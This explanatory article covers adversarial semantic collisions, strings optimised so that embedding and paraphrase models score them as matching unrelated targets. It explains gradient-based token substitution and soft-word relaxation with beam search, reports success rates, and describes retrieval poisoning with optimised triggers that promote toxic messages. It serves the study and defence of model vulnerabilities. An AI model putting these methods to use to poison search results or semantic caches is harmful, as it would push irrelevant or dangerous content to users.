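# Semantic Collisions: Unrelated Texts That Similarity Models Score as Alike

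## How similarity models turn two texts into a score

A similarity model is a neural network that takes two texts and returns a score meant to measure how similar their meanings are. Search engines use these scores to rank documents, and question-and-answer websites use them to find duplicate posts. A semantic collision is a text that a model scores as similar to another text even though their meanings are unrelated. A collision can push an irrelevant article to the top of search results or cause a website to merge a user's question with an advertisement.

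Song, Rush and Shmatikov introduced semantic collisions as a class of vulnerability in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020). In one of their examples, the target text, which the model must score as similar to the collision, is "Does cannabis oil cure cancer? Or are the sellers hoaxing?" Their search program produced the string "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince", and a model for recognising paraphrases gave at least 99% confidence that the two meant the same thing.

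Song and colleagues barred the program from using the target's content words and at least several hundred of the words that the model scored as closest to it, but the string still contains "marijuana" and "Seller". A person might guess that the two texts share a subject, though nobody would call the string a paraphrase. Other examples have no such overlap. For a news sentence about the EMC shares that stockholders of a company called Legato would receive, the program found a string beginning "moreover author elk telling assert honest exact inventions", which scored 96.7%.

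### From text to vector

A similarity model first splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("hoaxing" might become "hoax" and "ing"). Because a neural network computes with numbers, the model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its fixed vocabulary. Its layers then adjust each token's vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" beside "river" gets a different vector from "bank" beside "loan".

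That leaves one vector per token, but comparing whole texts usually requires one vector per text. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how a current open model from Google combines the token vectors. Its 24 layers compute 512 numbers for each token. The model averages these vectors, converts the average into 768 numbers with one more linear step, and divides the result by its own length so that every text's vector has length 1. This vector is the text's embedding. Other models skip the averaging and use the vector at a special marker that they add to the beginning or end of the text.

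To compare two embeddings, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$, the dot product is $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$ and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$ and the two point in nearly the same direction. With $w = (-4, 3)$ in place of $v$, the dot product is $-12 + 12 = 0$, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle.

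Some systems use the dot product alone. If $v$ doubles to $(8, 6)$, its dot product with $u$ doubles to 48, but the cosine stays at 0.96 because it ignores length. The two measures are identical for vectors of length 1. Otherwise the dot product has no upper limit, so a score means little unless the reader knows which model produced it. In one dialogue model that Song and colleagues attacked, the correct replies had an average score of 17.14.

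Nothing in this arithmetic refers to meaning. Two texts with similar meanings get similar directions only to the extent that training has arranged it.

### Embedding texts separately or reading them together

A model that embeds each text on its own and then compares the two vectors is a bi-encoder. If $f$ is the network and $s$ the comparison, usually the cosine, its score for texts $a$ and $b$ is

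$$s(f(a), f(b)).$$

A cross-encoder joins the two texts into one input and outputs a score directly:

$$f(a \oplus b),$$

where $\oplus$ means putting one text after the other. The cannabis example comes from a model of this second kind. Its last step is a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the "99% confidence" is the sigmoid's output. It is a learned number like any other, and no separate check stands behind it.

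Bi-encoders are used alongside cross-encoders because they are much faster. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) gives the example of finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A cross-encoder has to process all $10{,}000 \times 9{,}999 / 2 = 49{,}995{,}000$ pairs, which took about 65 hours on one graphics processor of the time. A bi-encoder computes the 10,000 embeddings in about 5 seconds and compares them all in about 0.01 seconds. A search service can also compute its documents' embeddings in advance and store them.

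This saving comes with some loss of accuracy. A cross-encoder can compare the two texts word by word, whereas a bi-encoder has to compress each text without any information about the other. When Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, with the test topic left out of training, the bi-encoder's correlation with human ratings was about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale. Many systems therefore combine the two. The documentation for *bge-base-en* (2023), an embedding model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), suggests fetching the top 100 documents with the bi-encoder and using a cross-encoder to pick the final three.

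### What the training pairs contain

A network that has only learned to predict words is a poor similarity model. Reimers and Gurevych took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, averaged its token vectors and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings. The correlation was 54.81 out of 100, worse than the 61.32 they got by averaging older, fixed word vectors. Training BERT on sentence pairs raised the correlation to 74.89. The model learns what counts as similar largely from those pairs.

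Human ratings of semantic textual similarity are the most direct source of training data. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual scale, which runs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning). "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" score 5. A sentence about a woman playing the violin and one about a young lady listening to the guitar score 1, because they share a topic but differ in meaning. Five crowd workers rated each pair, and the organisers averaged their ratings. A bi-encoder can learn from such data by reducing the squared error between the cosine similarity it computes for each pair and the human rating.

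The standard example of a 0, the lowest score, pairs "The black dog is running through the snow" with "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud". Even these sentences have something in common, since both are well-formed picture captions about something moving over bad ground. The organisers used word vectors to find sentences likely to overlap in meaning, because most random pairs would be uninteresting to rate. The average rating in 2017 was 2.2.

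Paraphrase datasets label each pair yes or no instead of rating its similarity. Song and colleagues attacked paraphrase models on two such datasets, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus and a set from the question-and-answer site Quora. The Microsoft corpus has 5,801 sentence pairs (Kumar, Upadhye and Piedy, 2026, *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity*). *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* (New) gives a typical Quora match, which pairs "Should I learn Python or Java first?" with a longer question asking which of the two languages to choose first. Quora's first sample held too many duplicates, so the company added non-matching pairs, some of them "related questions" on similar topics, according to its description of the data, reproduced in Baselight's *sambit7 first quora dataset*. A model can do well on such data by learning to tell matches from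 non-matching pairs on similar topics. The Quora model that Song and colleagues attacked agreed with the human labels on 91.6% of ordinary Quora pairs.

Most current embedding models learn mainly by contrastive training, which needs no ratings. Each training example holds a query and a text that matches it. Trainers process the examples in batches, and the training objective pulls each query towards its own match and pushes it away from the matches of the other queries in the batch. This provides many unrelated pairs with no extra work, but they quickly stop being informative. In an experiment reported in *LLM2IR* (2026), training on such pairs alone drove the error to 0 after the first batch. That setup was unusually easy because the matching texts could be overlapping cuts from the same document. The standard remedy is to add hard negatives, which are texts that the model scores as similar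 to the query but that don't match it.

Trainers usually find hard negatives by searching a large collection for texts that score high against the query. Some of these texts are correct answers that nobody had labelled, so trainers discard the most suspicious ones. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which covers search over images of document pages, keeps only candidates that score below 95% of the true match's score. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ignores any non-match that scores more than 0.1 above the true match. Both rules assume that a very high score means an overlooked match. That assumption fails for collisions, so these rules could keep the model from learning from a strong collision in its training data.

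Nonsense text is unlikely to appear in these collections by accident, though, because both sides of each pair were written by a person or by a language model imitating one (Zhang and colleagues generated about 150 million pairs that way). Ordinary training includes sensible questions paired with unrelated sensible sentences, but it does not deliberately pair a question with a string like "der Seller chem Wad" and label the pair "unrelated". The model returns a score for any string, yet its training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{70}$ different strings of 15 tokens, while EmbeddingGemma 2 processed about 2.9 trillion tokens of text, images, sound and video in its whole training.

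### Thresholds and rankings

Systems put the score to use in two ways, and a collision succeeds differently in each.

With a threshold, the system treats two texts as matching when their score exceeds a fixed value. Duplicate removal works this way, as does a semantic cache, which stores past questions with their answers and returns a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. A collision only has to score above the threshold, regardless of what other texts exist or how much higher a true paraphrase would score. With a ranking, the system sorts the candidates by score and takes the best, as in document search or choosing a reply from a list. The score a collision needs then depends on the other candidates, because it has to score higher than they do.

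Song and colleagues found that collisions scoring lower on average than genuine text nearly always passed a threshold but often failed to reach the top of a ranking. One of their methods produced fairly fluent collisions for the Microsoft paraphrase data with an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.87 for true paraphrases, and 98.6% of them succeeded because anything above 0.5 counted as a match. In document search, the same method's collisions averaged 0.77, compared with 1.34 for the best real sentence on each topic. When inserted into articles that had ranked between 900 and 1,000, these collisions moved 60.6% of the articles into the top 100 but only 12.3% into the top ten. The comparison is loose because the two models use different scales and tasks.

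Thresholds can be unreliable even without an attacker. BAAI warns that scores from its model fall roughly between 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 doesn't indicate similarity, and advises users to choose a threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.9, based on their own data. Scores from *e5 large*, another embedding model, range from about 0.7 to 1.0, according to its documentation. In a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user reports scores of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read", and 0.82 for "here" and some random typing. The developer replies that only the order of the scores matters, which is reasonable for a model meant for ranking but doesn't help someone who has to set a threshold.

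A threshold also doesn't carry over from one model to another. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?*, lists three questions that score between 0.77 and 0.79 against the same passage on an older OpenAI model and between 0.20 and 0.25 on a newer one. The two models also rank the questions in a different order. A cut-off of 0.7 would accept all three questions on the older model and reject all three on the newer one.

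Some developers now adjust absolute scores during training. Schechter Vera and colleagues added small penalties to make the scores of matches and hard negatives suit threshold tasks, and another term that pushes the vectors of random pairs towards a right angle. These random pairs are again ordinary training inputs.

### Current models and access to them

Song and colleagues attacked models built on BERT and its close relatives. Developers now start from much larger models. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba, turned the Qwen3 language models into embedding models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and embeddings of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. They also built cross-encoders from the same language models. These put both texts into a prompt, and the score is the weight the model gives to answering "yes" rather than "no". Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small*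 (2026) starts from the smallest Qwen3 model. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from Google's Gemini and places text, images, audio and video in one space of 3,072 dimensions. The final comparison of embeddings has hardly changed. Gemini Embedding 2 still averages token vectors and learns from cosine similarities, and *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar method, with broad contrastive training followed by training on hard negatives.

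An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's architecture and parameters, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to a text would affect the score. Song and colleagues assumed white-box access throughout. Anyone has this access to a model with published parameters, such as Qwen3 Embedding or EmbeddingGemma 2. Black-box access means being able to send in texts and get back embeddings, scores or only a ranking, without seeing the architecture or parameters. Google offered this kind of access to the model in *Gemini Embedding* (2025) through a programming interface.

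The two situations are less separate than the definitions suggest. In the first stage of training, Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 almost entirely to match the embeddings of Gemini Embedding 2. The match is only partial, because later contrastive training adapted the embedding space to the smaller model. But an attacker can still download and inspect a model that was first trained to copy one whose parameters Google keeps private.

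## What counts as a collision between unrelated texts

A text $c$ is a semantic collision for a target text $x$ when two conditions hold:

1. The model's score $S(x, c)$ reaches the threshold $\tau$ or, in a ranking, places $c$ at or near the top.
2. $x$ and $c$ are unrelated by some standard other than the model's own score.

Anyone who can run the model can check the first condition, but the second requires a judgement about meaning. Song and colleagues defined their search as maximising $S(x, c)$ subject to the two texts being semantically unrelated. No program can compute that constraint directly, so they used a computable substitute.

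The standard for calling two texts unrelated has to come from outside the model, because the model itself scores a collision as similar to its target. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses an outside standard for images. It defines a successful attack as one that changes the label given by an oracle, meaning a source of correct answers. A panel of people served as the oracle. An altered picture of an 8 counted as a success if more than 70% of the panel agreed that it now showed some other digit, regardless of how any model classified it.

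### Unrelated is stricter than dissimilar

There is no such obvious question to ask a panel about sentences. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?* (Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad, 2021) distinguishes similarity from relatedness. Two sentences are similar if they are paraphrases or if one entails the other, so that the second must be true whenever the first is. They are related if their meanings have anything in common, including a topic. All similar pairs are therefore related, but many related pairs are not similar, such as "There was a lemon tree next to the house" and "The boy enjoyed reading under the lemon tree". Showing that a supposed collision is not a paraphrase of its target therefore doesn't show that the two are unrelated, because they might still share a topic.

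People rank relatedness quite consistently. Abdalla and colleagues showed raters four sentence pairs at a time and asked which was the most related and which the least. A pair's score was the share of times raters picked it as most related minus the share as least related. The researchers then split the answers into two halves and scored all 5,500 pairs from each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84.

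But a ranking doesn't show where "unrelated" begins, and different people may draw that line in different places. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), a competition on relatedness in African and Asian languages, used the same comparative method because it found no clear boundary and no agreed definition in the literature. Under the rating guidelines for *SemRel2024* (2024), a collection covering 13 languages, pairs with something specific in common tend to be more related than pairs loosely about the same topic. By that guideline, the cannabis question and the string containing "marijuana" and "Seller" would probably rank low, but not at the bottom.

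A collision could also be defined by what the system does with the match. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a semantic cache's match as a false positive if the stored answer would be wrong for the new question. This is easier to judge than relatedness, but it also includes related texts. The answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is wrong for "What is the capital of Austria?", even though the questions are clearly related. For their deliberate attacks, they therefore also require that the attacker's text differ in meaning from the victim's question.

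### Other errors that look like collisions

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered sentence that keeps the original meaning but causes a model to misclassify it, such as a reworded spam message that passes as normal mail. Song and colleagues call collisions the "inverse" of adversarial examples because in a collision the model scores two texts as similar even though their meanings are unrelated.

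Researchers who study adversarial examples also have trouble checking meaning, because they must show that the altered text still means the same thing. Sultana and colleagues had a language model rate how similar each altered message was to the original. When they used Llama-3-70B, it gave high scores to many texts from one of their two methods that manual inspection showed were short fragments of the original.

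Hard negatives are more like collisions. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the best-known collection, *PAWS*, to provide sentence pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Their program swapped words or phrases of the same type within a real sentence and kept the result if a language model assigned it about the same probability as the original. They also translated sentences into German and back to get more pairs with the same meaning. Five people then judged each pair, and individual raters agreed with the majority 92.0% of the time on sentences from Quora and 94.7% on those from Wikipedia. They kept only pairs on which at least four of the five raters agreed.

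A BERT model trained on Quora pairs classified over 90% of ordinary Quora pairs correctly, but only 33% of the PAWS pairs built from Quora. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are true paraphrases, so the model did little better than if it had always answered "paraphrase". Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its accuracy on PAWS pairs to 85%. These errors meet the first condition but not the second. The two flight queries concern the same places and the same means of travel, and Zhang, Baldridge and He call them related sentences.

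Embedding inversion uses almost the same search as a collision attack, but with the opposite aim. The attacker has only a text's embedding and tries to recover the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) frames the task as generating a text whose embedding is as close as possible to the given one. The same objective would also work for finding collisions in a bi-encoder. For inversion to succeed, however, the definition in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) requires the output to be approximately equal to the original text.

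Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested the method on commercial models. One network proposes a text from the embedding, and a second revises it for up to five rounds, stopping early if the cosine between the attempt and the target stops rising. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. If the loop ends on an unrelated text with a high cosine, the inversion has failed, but the attacker has found a collision. This is probably rare, because both networks were trained on ordinary web passages and so tend to propose ordinary text.

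Models also make mistakes on natural text with no attacker involved. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give a lower bound for caches. Let $h$ be the probability that an incoming question matches a particular stored one. Then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{match}) \ge 1 - \frac{\Pr(\text{stored answer is right})}{h}.$$

The bound holds because correct matches can't outnumber the questions that the stored answer fits. If the answer fits 2% of incoming questions and the cache returns it for 5%, at least $1 - 0.02/0.05 = 60\%$ of those returns are wrong.

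Most accidental false matches probably involve related questions. When a model accidentally scores two unrelated texts as alike, the match differs from a deliberate collision only in its origin. That difference matters for measurement because a test set of natural pairs shows how often a model errs on text people write, but never contains the strings searched to find deliberate collisions.

### How Song and colleagues secured unrelatedness

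Song and colleagues replaced the second condition with their word filter. It barred the target's content words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as closest to the target.

This filter depends on the model under attack, because it ranks words by the same score $S$ that the collision is meant to inflate. If $S$ is too low for a word related to the target, the filter lets the word through, which is presumably how "marijuana" survived for a question about cannabis oil. The filter also checks words one at a time, so several permitted words can still suggest the topic together.

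As a check on the results, Song and colleagues used BERTScore, a measure introduced by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, to grade machine translations and image captions against human-written references. It compares texts token by token. A language model computes a vector for each token in context, and each token is then paired with its closest counterpart in the other text. Let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be the vectors of the reference's tokens and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ those of the candidate's, all scaled to length 1. Then

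$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\,(u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\,(u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall $R$ measures how much of the reference has a counterpart in the candidate, precision $P$ measures the reverse, and $F$ combines them. For example, the reference might be "cats sleep" and the candidate "dogs nap outside" (the cosines here are invented). If "cats" is closest to "dogs" at 0.8 and "sleep" to "nap" at 0.9, recall is $(0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85$. If the best match for "outside" is "sleep" at 0.4, precision is $(0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3 = 0.70$, and $F$ is about 0.77.

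Raw scores fall within a narrow band, so Zhang, Kishore and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, $(F - b)/(1 - b)$, where $b$ is the average score of a million random sentence pairs from the web. With $b = 0.6$, the 0.77 above would become 0.42. A random pair scores about 0 on this scale, and a worse match scores below 0. Song and colleagues' scores are almost certainly rescaled, since many are negative. The table compares genuine matches with the output of their three search methods. The first does not constrain fluency, the second favours probable words and pads the text with common ones, and the third steers a language model towards fluent text.

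| Task | Genuine match | Unconstrained | Padded | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, Microsoft corpus ($F$) | 0.66 | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.12 |
| Paraphrase, Quora ($F$) | 0.68 | −0.17 | −0.34 | −0.09 |
| Document search ($P$) | 0.17 | −0.34 | −0.48 | −0.11 |
| Dialogue replies ($P$) | 0.14 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| Summary sentences ($F$) | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.36 | −0.25 |

The gap is wide on the paraphrase tasks but much narrower in dialogue, because even a correct reply has a BERTScore of only 0.14. A good reply need not resemble the remark it answers, so a low BERTScore in dialogue is weak evidence that a reply is irrelevant.

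### A neural score checking a neural score

BERTScore is itself a similarity score computed by a neural network. If such scores can be badly wrong about strange strings, BERTScore is doubtful evidence of what those strings mean. Elaasar and Lopes use it for the opposite purpose, taking a high BERTScore as a sign that they have recovered the gist of a text.

The scores also reflect fluency. Two random web sentences are already unrelated, so a score well below theirs can't simply mean "more unrelated". Song and colleagues explain that the nonsensical collisions score lowest because garbled text gives each token an unusual context and hence an unusual vector. Garbled text on the *same* topic as the target might score low too, but they report no test of this. The fluent collisions, which score around −0.1, are therefore better evidence of unrelated meaning than the nonsensical ones, despite the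 latter's lower scores.

A low score from a second model could also mean only that the collision doesn't work on that model. None of the collisions that Song and colleagues built on BERT for the Microsoft corpus worked on a RoBERTa model, and Zhang, Kishore and colleagues recommend RoBERTa-large for BERTScore in English. A string tuned to one model may get a low score from another even if it shares a topic with the target.

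BERTScore is also far from exact on well-formed sentences. In ordinary Quora data, it scored a randomly chosen paraphrase above a randomly chosen non-paraphrase about 76% of the time. On PAWS pairs, also from Quora, it did so about 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These comparisons are harder than telling a paraphrase from incoherent text, but they show that people need to check BERTScore's scores.

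The BERTScore check has some value because the search never tried to lower that score, so nothing pushed its errors in the attackers' favour. Some of the published examples are also clearly unrelated on reading. One target sentence describes which executives of the company PCCW will report to a Mr So, and its fluent collision reads "in 1989 and joined the new york giants in 1990".

Song and colleagues report no human ratings, which would have been the natural independent check on whether the texts are unrelated. Raters for PAWS took about 24 seconds per judgement, so five judgements on each of 1,000 collisions would take only about 33 hours in total. A yes-or-no question about paraphrase would show only that the texts are dissimilar, not that they are unrelated. To test relatedness, raters could compare collisions with random sentence pairs using the method of Abdalla and colleagues. A ranking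 has no zero point of its own, but collisions ranked no higher than the random pairs could be counted as unrelated.

An entailment model, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, would add less. It could confirm that a collision doesn't follow from its target. But it would also label the two lemon-tree sentences "neither", so that label can't separate unrelated texts from related ones. An entailment model is also another neural network, with no guarantee of sensible output on nonsense.

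### Hard cases

A paraphrase model matched the string beginning "moreover author elk telling assert honest exact inventions" to a sentence about company shares. The string clearly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is unclear because it has no meaning to compare. One can say either that it shares nothing with the target sentence or that the question of relatedness doesn't apply. Existing ratings don't settle this, since the PAWS annotators rejected or repaired incoherent sentences before anyone compared meanings.

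The doubt hardly matters in a working system, because no user would accept the string as a paraphrase. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) takes this practical view and treats passages of randomly drawn words as irrelevant to any query. That assumption is safe for random words, but a search for high-scoring strings can select words related to the query. For "How can I slowly lose weight?", Song and colleagues' program found one string containing "fitness" and another containing "fat" and "burner". Neither string is a sentence, but a reader could guess the subject, so they meet the second condition only in part.

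Many attacks join a readable message to a trigger, a string optimised to raise the similarity score. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, appended triggers to toxic statements and aimed each at a single search query. On the embedding model MiniLM, the average cosine similarity with the query was 0.016 for the statement alone and 0.974 with the trigger. The combined text scores as similar to the query, but whether the two are unrelated depends on which part of the text one judges, since the trigger may consist largely of words about the query even though the message has nothing to do with it.

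In Ben-Tov and Sharif's Harry Potter example, the trigger is "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies", and the message it promotes, "Voldemort was right all along!", is also about Harry Potter. The text is unwanted in the search results, but it is related to the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif measure whether the text ranks highly while carrying the attacker's message, so it doesn't need to be unrelated.

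Tamber and Lin also tested the reverse mixture, putting one random sentence at the start of a relevant passage. GPT-4o, judging relevance, rated 97.9% of the resulting passages highly relevant or better. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep readers from seeing the inserted sentence, but the passage as a whole is still related to the query, so it does not meet the second condition for a collision.

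A text that merely repeats the query may not meet either condition. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, filling the space after a toxic message with the query gave an average cosine of 0.618 on MiniLM and 0.881 on another model, E5. Whether 0.618 is high depends on the model, since E5 gave the toxic message 0.685 with nothing added. A text that contains the query is also related to it, even if it is useless as an answer. When Tamber and Lin inserted queries into random passages, search models often ranked the results in the top five, while GPT-4o rated none of them highly relevant. Song and colleagues avoided the problem by barring the target's content words from their collisions.

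The last case is a pair that differs only by a negation, such as "Which painkillers are safe in pregnancy?" and "Which painkillers are not safe in pregnancy?" A similarity model may well score the pair above its threshold, and a cache that relied on that score could return a dangerous answer. But the pair fails the second condition, because the two questions share their whole subject. *Just Rank* (2022), a critique of similarity benchmarks, uses opposites to show how similarity differs from relatedness. Words with opposite meanings should rank near the bottom for similarity but high for relatedness. A high score for the painkiller questions is therefore the same kind of error as the one on the two flight queries.

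## Finding a colliding text with gradients

To find a collision for a target text $x$, an attacker searches for the string with the highest score:

$$\max_{c}\; S(x, c)$$

Here $c$ can be any fixed-length string of permitted tokens. Song and colleagues apply their word filter to the vocabulary before the search starts, so every string the search can produce already satisfies the filter.

No computer can try every string. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about $10^{135}$ strings of 30 tokens. Improving a single string one token at a time is also slow if the attacker tests every possible replacement. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so a string of 20 tokens has about 610,000 possible single-token replacements, and testing each one requires running the whole network.

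With white-box access, the attacker can use gradients instead. The gradient of a score with respect to a list of numbers measures how fast the score rises as each number increases. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's parameters, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and calculates the gradient with respect to the input. This works directly for images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter. It doesn't work directly for text, because a word such as "carbon" is either in the string or not.

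After the network looks up each token's stored vector, it does only ordinary arithmetic, so an attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows which way to move a token's vector to raise the score. But a small step in that direction usually ends at a point between tokens, which no text can produce. Attackers have two main ways around this. Token substitution uses the gradient only to guess which real token would raise the score. Relaxation allows blends of tokens during the search and converts them into real tokens afterwards.

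### Replacing one token at a time

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard form of token substitution to fool a news classifier that read text letter by letter. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the classifier's label from World (57% confidence) to Sci/Tech (95%).

They write each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that letter's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. Replacing $a$ with $b$ removes the 1 at $a$'s place and adds a 1 at $b$'s. The estimated change in the classifier's loss, or error, is therefore the derivative at $b$'s place minus the derivative at $a$'s. For a similarity model that looks up a stored vector $e_t$ for each token $t$, the same reasoning gives an estimate for replacing $t$ with another token $v$:

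$$S(x, c_{t \to v}) - S(x, c) \;\approx\; (e_v - e_t) \cdot \nabla_{e_t} S(x, c)$$

The left side is the true change in the score. The right side multiplies the distance moved, $e_v - e_t$, by the slope at the starting point. A round of the search has four steps:

1. Run the model on the current string and calculate the gradient at one position.
2. Compute the estimate for every token in the vocabulary and shortlist those with the highest values.
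3. Put each shortlisted token into the string, run the model and record the true score.
4. Keep the best replacement if it raises the score, then move to another position.

The second step requires only one dot product per token, so the attacker can consider the whole vocabulary while running the full network perhaps a hundred times.

A small example shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose that a model adds up a text's token vectors and compares the sum with the target's embedding by cosine. (Averaging would give the same cosine.) The target's embedding is $u = (1, 0)$. The current string has two tokens with stored vectors $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$. Their sum is $m = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the score is $3/5 = 0.6$. The attacker wants to replace the second token. When $u$ has length 1, the gradient of the cosine is

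$$\nabla S = \frac{1}{\|m\|}\left(u - S\,\frac{m}{\|m\|}\right) = \frac{(1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8)}{5} = (0.128, -0.096).$$

The score should rise if the vector's first number grows or its second number shrinks. The table applies the estimate to four possible replacements.

| Replacement | Stored vector | $e_v - e_t$ | Estimated change | True change | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −6) | (1, −8) | +0.896 | +0.107 | 0.707 |
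| B | (4, 2) | (2, 0) | +0.256 | +0.181 | 0.781 |
| C | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | +0.192 | +0.232 | 0.832 |
| D | (0, 3) | (−2, 1) | −0.352 | −0.404 | 0.196 |

An attacker who shortlists A, B and C and runs the model on each finds that C is the best. An attacker who trusted the estimate alone would have chosen A, whose predicted score of 1.496 is impossible for a cosine. The estimate for A is wrong because the gradient describes the score only near the current vector, and A's vector is far from it.

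Real models have the same problem. When Su and colleagues compared the estimates with the true effects of replacements, the token with the highest estimate was the best choice only 9% of the time, while the ten highest estimates included the best token 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore useful for ruling out most of the vocabulary but unreliable for picking the best token from what remains.

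The formula above treats $S$ as a similarity score to be raised. Song and colleagues reverse the subtraction and subtract the new token's vector from the old one's, which would rank D first in the example. Their version is right if $S$ is a loss, which the attacker wants to lower, and they later describe choosing the word with the lowest loss.

This method is better suited to finding collisions than to its original task, in which Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted altered texts to keep their meaning. When they replaced whole words instead of letters, they allowed only replacements with a similar vector and the same part of speech, and excluded common function words. Under those rules, one or two replacements fooled a classifier of film reviews on only 41 texts, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. A collision doesn't have to preserve anything from the starting text, so the search can replace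 every token.

### Blending words and converting them back

Song and colleagues used token substitution as a baseline and developed a relaxation method, which they call "aggressive". Of their three search methods, it is the only unconstrained one. Each position in the string holds a soft word, a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of the words' stored vectors. Since the weights can change gradually, the attacker can follow the gradient directly.

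To keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1, the program stores an unrestricted number $z_w$ for each word $w$ and applies the softmax function:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w/\tau}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the weight goes to the highest-scoring word. With three words and $z = (2, 1, 0)$, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first word has more than 99.99% of the weight, so the blend is almost a real word. Song and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 in this method, so their soft words could remain well mixed.

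The search starts with every $z_w$ at 0, which gives all words equal weight. The program then takes 30 small steps of gradient ascent, each adding a little of the gradient to $z$:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z S(x, \check{c})$$

where $\check{c}$ is the string of soft words and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. All positions change together, which gives this method an advantage over token substitution. Two replacements may raise the score only in combination, and a search that accepts one replacement at a time, and only if it helps at once, can miss the pair.

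After these steps, each position in the string still holds a blend of words. Song and colleagues choose the final words with beam search, which builds the string from left to right while keeping several versions. At the first position, the program tries the highest-weighted words, leaves the later positions as blends and computes the score of each resulting string. It keeps the few beginnings that score best, extends each with the highest-weighted words for the second position, and continues to the end. Taking only the highest-weighted word at every position worked poorly because it ignores how the chosen words affect one another.

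For the Microsoft paraphrase data, each string had 20 positions. At each position, the program tried 30 words for each of the 10 versions it kept, so a full pass needed at most $20 \times 10 \times 30 = 6{,}000$ scores. Testing every single-token replacement once would take about a hundred times as many.

If the result can still improve, the program turns the real words back into soft ones and repeats the process. It uses label smoothing, which gives the chosen word a weight of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among all the others. If the chosen word had all the weight, the softmax would barely respond to small changes and the gradient would vanish. The logarithms of the smoothed weights become the new values of $z$. Finding each collision took 10 to 60 seconds on one GeForce RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card.

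### Success rates on BERT-era models

Song and colleagues tested both methods in 2020 on models built from BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Task | Success means | Token substitution | Soft words and beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, Microsoft corpus | Score above 0.5 | 67.3% | 97.8% |
| Paraphrase, Quora | Score above 0.5 | 54.8% | 97.3% |
| Document search | Irrelevant article reaches the top ten | 0.0% | 49.9% |
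| Dialogue, bi-encoder | Collision ranks first among replies | 78.5% | 99.8% |
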